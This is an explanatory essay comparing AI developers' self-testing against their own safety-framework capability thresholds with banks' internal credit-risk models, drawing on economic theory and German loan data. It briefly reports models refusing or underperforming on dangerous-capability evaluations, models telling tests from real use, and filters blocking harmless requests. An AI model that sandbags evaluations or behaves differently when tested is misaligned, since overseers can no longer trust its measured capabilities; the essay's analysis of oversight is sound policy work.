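# Do firms that test themselves against their own safety thresholds miss crossings? Evidence from bank capital rules and AI safety frameworks

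## How firms come to test themselves against their own thresholds

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety rules for themselves. Each company names abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what it will do if a model has them. The same company then runs the tests that decide whether a model has them. Large banks have worked under a similar arrangement for about twenty years. Many of them use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much of their owners' money they must keep at stake. In both industries, the firm that does the measuring is worse off if the result is high. The question is whether this leads to tests that rarely show a threshold has been crossed, and so to missed dangers.

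In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was about to release Claude Mythos 5.1 and tested it against two of its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type. In the *System Card* (2026) that accompanied the release, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 but concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

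An AI developer that finds its model has an ability that crosses a safety threshold generally has to put stronger safeguards around the model before selling it, and must delay the release if those safeguards aren't ready. Most of the people who design, run and interpret the tests work for the company whose release would be delayed.

### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

A published policy of this kind is called a safety framework, though companies have their own names for it. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These include automated exams, "red teaming", where experts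 spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model, and "uplift trials", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

The results rarely give a plain yes or no, so someone has to judge whether they show that a model has crossed a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked in advance as notable. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biologists who had worked with the model rated its usefulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, the score for help equal to a world-leading specialist's.

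Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a weapons test because it declines to answer. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1, and took several of the model's scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Better tools, better prompts and more computing time can also raise a score. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and a more determined tester might have got a higher score.

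Frameworks differ in what they require of a developer when a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place during development. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Meta's framework rules out releasing a high-risk model and calls for halting development of a critical one. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

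METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic (which revised its policy in February 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

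A firm's cost of crossing is everything it loses by declaring a threshold crossed, and OpenAI has been unusually open about one case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models, a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind, and new monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The threshold did not cause all of these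 losses, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Still, a firm can lose a lot from even a possible crossing, and OpenAI announced this one anyway.

Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can also add little to what a firm has to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for extending the existing biological safeguards to a wider set of uses once a model passes CB-2. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but had already chosen to restrict it in much this way, so finding a crossing might have added little. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, describes the same pattern with the preceding model, Mythos 5, and proposes official warning levels for the grey area below a threshold.

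### Where the frameworks came from

METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a special kind of policy was needed because developers had to prepare for abilities that no model yet had. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR listed twelve that December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

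Some important developers are missing from that list. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) among the companies that had made the Seoul promise but not yet kept it.

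The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it. Developers still write the thresholds themselves. The law's first duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

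### The same position in banking

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose it lends 100, of which 92 comes from depositors and 8 from its owners. The owners' 8 is called capital, and it absorbs losses first. If the borrower fails to repay 5, the owners lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the borrower fails to repay 10, the capital is gone and the bank has 2 less than it owes depositors. Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, which is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from owners or similar sources that can absorb losses. Bankers tend to regard capital as more expensive than deposits because shareholders want a higher return.

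A safe loan needs less of this cushion than a risky one, so the rules adjust for risk. The bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the asset is, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets (Arnal and Lannoo, *Do Not Blame Basel*, 2026). The capital requirement is a percentage of that total. If the requirement is 8%, a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 100% counts as 100 and needs 8 of capital. With a risk weight of 40%, the same loan counts as 40 and needs 3.2.

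The borrower is no safer in the second calculation, but the bank is much better off. Its 8 of capital can now support loans of 250 instead of 100. If it makes only the one loan and keeps all 8 behind it, it can report a capital ratio of 20% (8 divided by 40) instead of 8%. If it holds only the 3.2 and the loan earns 1 a year, the owners make about 31% on their money instead of 12.5%, leaving aside the interest on the extra borrowing. For a bank, the penalty for crossing a threshold is the extra capital it would have to hold under a higher risk estimate.

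Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators set the risk weights from 1988 using a few broad categories. A loan to a company generally counted at 100% whether the company was solid or close to failure. Risk weights that the regulator fixes in this way make up the standardised approach. Under Basel II, which banks began to apply from about 2007, a bank could instead use an internal model for its loans, with its supervisor's approval. An internal model is the bank's own statistical model of its borrowers. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, in the more advanced version, also how much the borrower would owe at that moment and what share of it the bank would lose. A formula in the rules converts these estimates into a risk weight.

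Supervisors had good reasons for allowing this. Arnal and Lannoo write that a capable bank may measure its risks more precisely than a uniform rule can, and that having to build a model gives the bank an incentive to understand its own loans. But a low risk weight may reflect either a safe borrower or a model that underestimates risk, and the capital ratio is the same either way. Regulators have since introduced a rule, called the output floor, that limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets.

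The parallel between banks and AI developers is imperfect. A bank gains a little from every reduction in its risk estimate, while a developer gains only if a lower test result keeps its model below a threshold. Regulators set a bank's capital requirement and must approve its risk model, whereas an AI developer typically chooses the threshold and the test and decides what the result means. Outsiders can also back-test a bank's estimates, or compare them with what later happened, because borrowers eventually repay or default. AI testing mostly lacks this check.

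### Four routes to a missed crossing

Under-detection means failing to find or declare that a threshold has been crossed. A firm can under-detect by not testing, running weak tests, interpreting ambiguous results in its own favour, or moving the threshold.

Skipping a test can be sensible. For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic reserves the right to skip its most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, because they are unlikely to change the assessment. But someone then has to judge a model unremarkable without the studies that might have shown otherwise. The Future of Life Institute found a larger gap at xAI, which had no test data on whether its models could do AI research. A bank would have a similar gap if it never checked an old model against recent defaults.

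Testing is weak mainly when it fails to elicit a model's full abilities. The tester may use a model that refuses half the questions, or leave out tools a real attacker would have. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain a commitment on elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even an honest tester could miss a dangerous ability. A bank's testing is weak if it estimates default rates from a run of prosperous years.

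It is harder to show that a firm has read its results too favourably, because the favourable reading may be right. In its work on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five small teams use the model to plan a defence of crops against an engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so this looks like evidence of a crossing. But the test had only five teams and one harmless task, the specialists kept a modest edge, and nobody had shown that the specialists were among the world's best. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak ideas and poor judgment elsewhere. In a separate test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the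 range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people.

Each of these readings is defensible, but nobody had said in advance what result would count as a crossing. Anthropic had already called its CB-2 finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, says the next finding rests mostly on the model's failures of judgment and ideas in red teaming, which are hard to quantify. When Mythos 5.2 appeared in November, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

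The remaining option is to move the threshold. A bank has to lobby for a lower requirement, whereas a developer can edit its own framework. Edits are often justified, as when a definition proves unclear, and they can make a framework more cautious. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind added a new set of capability levels to its 2025 framework. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is an improvement or a weakening. They also found that thresholds often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable definition. A developer can move such a threshold by reinterpreting the word, without editing the framework.

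### Intent, drift and false alarms

Any of these routes can be deliberate. A manager who suspects that a thorough test would come out positive can order a quick one, and a bank can pick the model that gives the lowest weights, knowing that it is wrong. But firms can also miss crossings when nobody does this, through choices that everyone involved could defend. One team might drop an expensive trial because the last model did badly on it, and another might keep last year's test settings because the release is close. When a score is alarmingly high, people look for a flaw in the test and find one, since most tests have flaws. They don't inspect the test this way when the score is reassuring.

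Small lapses of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a firm catches a crossing only if it runs the relevant test, runs it at full strength, reads the result correctly and leaves the threshold unchanged. If it does each of these nine times in ten, independently of the others, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of crossings and misses about a third. The figures are invented, but they show how a firm can have a poor detection rate without any dishonest employees. Drift and deceit may look identical in the records outsiders see, but they probably need different remedies, since a penalty for lying does little to deter people who believe their own results.

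A firm could easily avoid missing crossings by making its tests trigger on everything, but this would hurt users as well as the firm. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on the public version of its September model block some harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that an earlier release transferred users to a weaker model over a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. In banking, a risk weight that is too high makes a sound loan look unattractive. So a low number of declared crossings doesn't prove that the tests missed any, because the models may really have been below the threshold.

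Developers do not always wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The tests did not show whether these were real crossings or false alarms.

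## What economic theory predicts when the tested party designs the test

For decades, economists have studied firms that design their own tests, mostly polluters, manufacturers and banks. Their models assume that a firm weighs what it gains from a result against what it loses. A firm can hide a bad result, design a test that seldom produces one, or not test at all. A fine for hiding results does little to discourage weak or missing tests.

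### Hiding a bad result

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money another way. The expected gain depends on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of losing 100 deters as well as a 50% chance of losing 20.

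Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model of law enforcement. An inspector examines people with probability p, and anyone caught pays a sanction s. Someone who reports the harm before being inspected pays a smaller sum r and avoids the inspection. A violator reports only if r is no greater than p × s.

For a firm with a capability threshold, the cost of crossing replaces r. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million by declaring a crossing, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one that it conceals. The sanction must then exceed $5 billion to make concealment more expensive than disclosure, though a risk-averse firm would need a smaller threat and a risk-seeking firm a larger one. The sanction includes everything the firm would lose on discovery, such as customers and the cost of safeguards it would have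 to build after all, so the fine itself could be lower. But at a 10% chance of discovery, the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 amounts to an expected $100,000, which is too little on its own to make a developer declare a crossing that would cost it $500 million.

Becker's analysis shows why governments might prefer severe sanctions to frequent inspections, since inspectors cost money and a fine only transfers it. But in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the sanction cannot exceed the violator's wealth. A developer worth $1 billion cannot lose $5 billion, so in the example the chance of discovery would have to rise above 50%. Unreliable inspections also raise the necessary sanction, from $5 billion to about $7.1 billion if inspectors miss three in ten real crossings when they examine the firm.

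A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering the penalty for violators who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell show that setting r equal to p × s persuades every violator to report without making the offence more attractive, and inspectors can then concentrate on everyone else. They think real discounts for confessing are often too small. Discounts have a limited effect with AI thresholds, because much of the cost of crossing one is the cost of the required safeguards. A regulator can waive a fine for a developer that comes forward, but waiving the safeguards would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

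The model's main limitation is its assumption that violators know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge this with the example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Likewise, a developer whose tests missed a crossing doesn't know there is anything to report.

### Designing a test that the firm usually passes

A firm can also get the result it wants without concealing anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but can choose which investigation to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would therefore acquit everyone without evidence and convict 30% with perfect evidence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and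 three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that needs a regulator's permission to release its models. Suppose that 30% of models are dangerous, and that the regulator allows release if a model that passes the test has at most a 10% chance of being dangerous. Out of 90 models, 27 are dangerous and 63 are safe. A perfect test would pass only the 63 safe ones, or 70%. But because the regulator accepts one dangerous model in every ten that pass, the developer's best test passes all 63 safe models and 7 of the 27 dangerous ones (about 26%). The developer can then release 70 models, or about 78%, while reporting every result truthfully.

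This test never fails a safe model, since the firm gains nothing from false alarms. An outsider who investigated every alarm would find them all genuine, but would learn nothing about the 7 dangerous models that passed. A firm's record of accurate alarms is therefore poor evidence that its test is good.

The regulator also gains little from such a test. In the courtroom example, a judge who acquits everybody is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is right about all of the 40% who are acquitted and half of the 60% who are convicted, which is again 70%, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation. A regulator can recover some of the benefit by being stricter. If it cut the acceptable risk from 10% to 1%, the firm's best test would pass only about 2.4% of dangerous models.

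The firm's best test also depends on what the regulator would do without one. Suppose only 5% of models were dangerous and the regulator still accepted a 10% risk. The regulator would then allow release without any evidence. A test that sometimes failed a model could only reduce the firm's sales, so the firm would do best with a test that reveals nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the test's designer reports the outcome honestly. They defend this assumption for settings where the law compels disclosure or researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that the result holds even if the designer may withhold outcomes, as long as the recipient knows which test the designer chose and can verify what the designer reveals. That condition is doubtful for AI, because outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer worked on elicitation. Against a fully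 rational regulator, 78% is the most the firm can achieve by any form of communication. But a regulator that overestimates how thorough the test is may allow more danger than it intended.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how common dangerous models are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the share of guilty defendants, though the judge still does. With AI, the regulator may not know the share of dangerous models. If half of all models were dangerous instead of the 30% the regulator assumes, a model that passed the firm's test would have about a 21% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator would still believe the chance was 10%.

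### Choosing not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model manufacturers that can pay to find out how harmful their products are, and ask whether the law should make them publish what they find. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but only up to a point, because they can't tell whether it is withholding a bad result or never tested.

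An invented example shows how disclosure rules affect testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and the manufacturer earns 100 if customers know it is safe and 20 if they know it is risky. Under mandatory disclosure, customers take silence to mean that the firm hasn't tested, and an untested product earns 50. A firm that tests earns 60 on average, so it will pay up to 10 for the test. Under voluntary disclosure, customers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding a bad result, so a silent firm earns only 40. A firm that tests earns 100 if the result is good and 40 if it is bad, or 70 on average, so it will pay up to 30. If the test costs 20, the firm runs it only under voluntary disclosure, when it can withhold a bad result.

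Mandatory disclosure still gives customers better information about whatever firms do know. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for choosing between them.

A developer with a capability threshold may have an even stronger reason than the manufacturer not to test. The manufacturer can make money from a good result, but a developer that is free to release an untested model gains little from a pass and stands to lose $500 million if the test finds a crossing. If the developer may not release the model without a test, the incentive reverses, because it has to test the model to sell it.

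Regulators could respond by requiring tests, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should require disclosure too. But regulators seldom know enough to specify every test that matters. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer could similarly run every required test and skip the one most likely to give a bad result.

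Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, changes the incentives more thoroughly. Customers no longer need to worry about the risk because the firm will compensate them, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to find out how harmful its product is, because it must pay for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a sufficiently careful firm pays nothing, and the original problem returns. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are customers and the firm can afford to compensate them. A biological attack could kill people who had never used the model, and the damage could far exceed the developer's assets.

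### Getting banks to report their risks

Bank supervisors eventually see which investments fail, so they can then penalize banks that reported low risk. In *Banks’ Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021), a bank that reports a lower risk gets a lower capital requirement immediately and pays a penalty only if the investment fails. Without penalties, every bank would report the lowest risk it could.

Sizova writes a risk-neutral bank's payoff per unit invested as 1 − K − ωT, where K is the capital required at the reported risk, T is the penalty attached to that report if the investment fails, and ω is the true probability of failure. Suppose a bank can save 4 of capital on an investment of 100 by understating its risk. If the true probability of failure is 10%, the penalty for the lower report must be at least 40 higher than for the accurate one to deter this. If the probability is 2%, it must be at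 least 200 higher, which is twice the whole investment and more than any bank could pay.

Penalties work badly against rare disasters. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) studies banks that know which of several plausible risk models is correct and may report a more flattering one. A supervisor can discourage this by penalising a bank whose losses were very unlikely under its own model, as the Basel rules have done for trading risk since 1996. But if the models differ only in what they imply about extreme losses, the supervisor discovers the deception when the bank is already bankrupt and can't pay the penalty. AI developers' thresholds for mass-casualty weapons raise the same problem. Several years without an attack prove little about the quality of a developer's tests, and a fine after an attack would come too late.

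A supervisor can instead set a minimum that ignores the bank's risk estimate, such as a leverage ratio, which requires owners to fund a fixed share of the bank's total assets regardless of risk. Blum (2007), in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, shows that such a rule may be necessary to make banks report truthfully when supervisors have little ability to identify or punish dishonest ones.

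Suppose a risky bank must hold capital of 8 per 100 of assets if it reports its risk honestly, but only 3 if it claims to be safe. Lying lets it hold 5 less. If the bank must hold at least 5 whatever risk it reports, lying lets it hold only 3 less. The minimum also gives the owners more to lose. If the bank loses 8, they bear 5 of the loss instead of 3, and depositors or the deposit insurer bear the rest. A supervisor who catches the bank lying also has more capital to penalise. Mariathasan and Merrouche, writing on the economics site VoxEU, point out that in Blum's model the banks with the least capital gain the most from manipulating their risk weights.

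Colliard's draft disagrees with Blum about the leverage ratio. The rule constrains the safest banks most, because their risk-based requirements are lowest, and they respond by lending less. Interest rates then rise, which makes lending more profitable for the riskier banks that the rule does not constrain and gives them more reason to understate their risks. Colliard attributes the disagreement to Blum's simpler model, which has only two types of bank and two sizes of loss. With a full range of both, Colliard finds it better to make the capital requirement less sensitive to the risk a bank reports. Both economists want to reduce what a bank gains from reporting a low estimate of its risk.

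Supervisors can also check the models before anything goes wrong. Prescott's *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (2004) recommends auditing apparently safe banks more intensively than risky ones, because safe banks are allowed to hold the least capital, which gives risky banks a reason to pose as safe. By the same logic, outsiders who review AI developers should spend more time on findings that a model is below a threshold than on declared crossings.

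Audits cost money, however. In the *Management Science* version of Colliard's model (2019), the supervisor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, partly to save on audits. A national supervisor may even tolerate biased models if it would prefer different capital requirements from those set internationally. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed could have a similar reason not to scrutinize them too closely.

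Colliard's 2015 draft also suggests how to distinguish strategic choices from honest mistakes. If a bank's model is wrong by accident, the error shouldn't depend on how much the bank gains from it. If banks choose their models strategically, more of them should choose optimistic models when demand for loans rises or capital rules tighten. The check is useful, but it probably can't separate liars from wishful thinkers, because employees who sincerely look harder for flaws in unwelcome results will also make more errors in the bank's favor when more money is at stake.

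### How honest testers lose crossings

A firm can weaken its tests without intending to. Suppose a test catches 80% of crossings, and a team repeats it whenever it triggers to confirm the result, declaring a crossing only if every run triggers. If the runs are independent, the team catches 64% of crossings with one repeat (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% with two. If the team instead repeated the test only when the first run did not trigger, and treated any trigger as a crossing, it would catch 96% with one repeat.

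The team does have a reason to repeat alarming results, because repeats weed out false alarms. If the test also flags 10% of safe models, then about 5 dangerous models and 57 safe ones from the earlier example of 90 pass after a single run. The risk after a pass is just under 9%, within the regulator's limit of 10%. If the team repeats every alarm once, it wrongly flags fewer than one safe model on average instead of about six. But almost 10 dangerous models now pass, and the risk after a pass rises above 13%. Nobody on the team has tried to get a convenient result, yet the firm's test is now close to the one Kamenica and Gentzkow's strategic designer would want, with few alarms, nearly all of them genuine.

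In practice, repeated tests are rarely independent. A model that triggered a test once will often trigger it again under the same conditions, so these figures may overstate the loss. The loss is largest when each repeat adds a new chance for the test to fail, for example through a different team or set of prompts.

Even a single honest test tends to detect a crossing late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models AI testing directly. It ranks tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimates an AI model's danger as the most severe one detected. It assumes that tests never give false positives, so the estimate is a lower bound on the actual danger.

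In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of detecting a crossing is 1 − exp(−r × g), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and g is how far the model has gone past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 1, testers have a 63% chance of detecting a model one unit past the threshold and about a 10% chance of detecting one a tenth of a unit past it. Doubling the sensitivity raises these figures to 86% and 18%. Even honest testers will usually miss a model that has only just crossed, which supports the LessWrong essay's proposal for warning levels below the threshold.

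Bova and colleagues attribute poor detection to uncertainty about how AI abilities will develop and to competition between developers. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Their formula is less useful for judging a particular company, because it puts all dangers on one scale and requires a figure for sensitivity, and they concede that accurate figures will usually be hard to get. It also doesn't explain how much sensitivity a firm will choose to pay for, which depends on the firm's incentives.

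### When a firm should test itself accurately

Self-testing should work best when outsiders are likely to discover a missed crossing, when declaring one costs the firm little, and when the firm itself would suffer from the harm. These conditions can partly substitute for each other. As a rough rule, a firm does better by finding and declaring a crossing if

C < p × s + b × H

where C is the cost of crossing, p the chance of discovery, s the sanction, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent, and b the share of that harm that the firm would bear. Take a cost of $500 million, a 10% chance of discovery, a sanction of $1 billion and an expected harm of $2 billion. Society should want the safeguards, which cost a quarter of the harm they prevent. The firm should want them only if it would bear more than 20% of the harm. If the chance of discovery rose above 50%, it should want them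 even if it bore none.

Discovery can deter weak testing as well as lying only if outsiders can find crossings that the firm missed. An auditor who only checks that the firm reported its results correctly would approve Kamenica and Gentzkow's 78% test. Outsiders need access to the model, or at least enough detail about the tests to judge how well they would have detected the danger.

A firm that has already built the safeguards, as Anthropic largely had for Mythos 5.1, loses little by crossing a threshold, so it has less reason than usual to avoid finding that it has crossed.

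OpenAI declared that Astra had possibly crossed a threshold, even though it expected the crossing to be expensive. But the company would have borne part of the harm from missing it, because a model capable of serious cyberattacks could damage OpenAI's own systems during development. The Hugging Face incident may also have made discovery seem more likely. A developer has less self-interest in detecting biological dangers, because most of the victims would be strangers.

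## Evidence from bank loans: did banks' own models understate credit risk?

Bank loans are useful for testing whether firms behave as economic theory predicts, because anyone with a bank's records can count the defaults a year after it made its estimates. Researchers with such records have compared banks' estimates with actual outcomes and with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. Most find that banks report less risk when they gain more from doing so. It is much harder to show that the banks knew their estimates were too low.

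### How a default probability becomes a risk weight

When a bank uses an internal model for loans to companies, its main input is the default probability, the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. This depends on the borrower, not the terms of the loan, so two banks lending to the same company should arrive at similar figures. The models rely mostly on company accounts but can also include judgments about factors such as the quality of management. Under the "foundation" version of the rules, regulators set the other inputs, including the share of an unsecured loan that the bank would lose in a default (45%). Banks using the "advanced" version estimate these inputs themselves.

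The Basel formula for the capital requirement starts from losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. In simplified form, the capital needed per unit lent is

L × (B − P) × m

where P is the ordinary default probability, B is the default probability in the very bad year, L is the share of the loan lost in a default, and m is an adjustment that depends mainly on the length of the loan. The formula sets B at about 2.3% for a company with an ordinary default probability of 0.06%, and at about 28% for a company at 5%. The bad year therefore multiplies the safe company's risk by almost 40 and the risky company's by less than 6. As a result, the risk weight rises steeply while default probabilities are small and then flattens out.

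A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 0.53% to 0.06% cuts the capital it needs for an unsecured loan of 100 from 6.1 to 1.9. Lowering an estimate of 5% by the same 0.47 percentage points cuts the requirement only from about 12.7 to 12.3. So a bank would save the most capital by lowering the estimates for its safest borrowers. Those estimates are also the hardest to check, because safe companies rarely default.

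### Two banks, one borrower, different rules

Germany introduced internal models in stages from 2007, which created something close to an experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that applied to use internal models were mostly the largest banks and accounted for about half of the loans. Each of these banks divided its loans into portfolios, and each portfolio stayed under the standardised approach until the supervisor approved the bank's models for it. The banks also reported default probabilities for portfolios awaiting approval, but these estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

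Behn and colleagues compared these banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default in the coming year. One bank had approval to use its internal model for the portfolio containing the loan, while another was still waiting. Only the bank with approval saved capital by reporting a low figure. Among loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012, default probabilities were 22 to 29% lower when the loan was under an internal model. The difference remained after allowing for some banks being more optimistic than others about all their borrowers. At the median default probability of 0.38%, correcting for a gap of this size would raise the capital needed for a €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

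The lower estimates were also less accurate. For loans under internal models, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted within a year. For loans still under the standardised approach, the same banks reported 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. An earlier draft by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) put the shortfall under internal models at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The shortfall varied with the economy, from about 1.5 points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010, so the recession probably accounts for some of it. But the recession affected both groups of loans, and the estimates under internal models were worse than the others by at least one percentage point in every year.

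To see where the shortfall mattered most, Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported default probability.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate divided by reported probability | Capital per 100 lent, using reported probabilities | Capital per 100 lent, using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
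| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The group that appeared safest accounts for €24.4 billion of this.

Some of the pattern in the table would appear even if every bank were honest, because random errors will put many companies whose risk the bank underestimated in the group with the lowest estimates. But random errors should also put many companies whose risk the bank overestimated in the highest group, so defaults there should be lower than estimated. They were about a fifth higher, so random error can't explain all of the underestimation.

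### Did the banks know?

The main evidence that banks' own models understated credit risk comes from interest rates. A bank that believes a borrower is safe should be willing to charge it a low rate. The average interest rate was 8.8% on loans under internal models and 7.9% on other loans. Behn and colleagues also found higher rates on loans under internal models when they compared loans to the same company in the same year. They conclude that the banks were aware of the risk and left it out of their reports to the supervisor.

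This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. The banks did not report interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only about 4% of observations. A bank can also charge a higher rate because the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere, a possibility that Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) raised in an earlier draft.

Behn and colleagues found no drop in banks' default estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio gained approval. A supervisor would easily have noticed such a drop. The underestimation was mostly in new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Loans under the standardised approach showed no such change.

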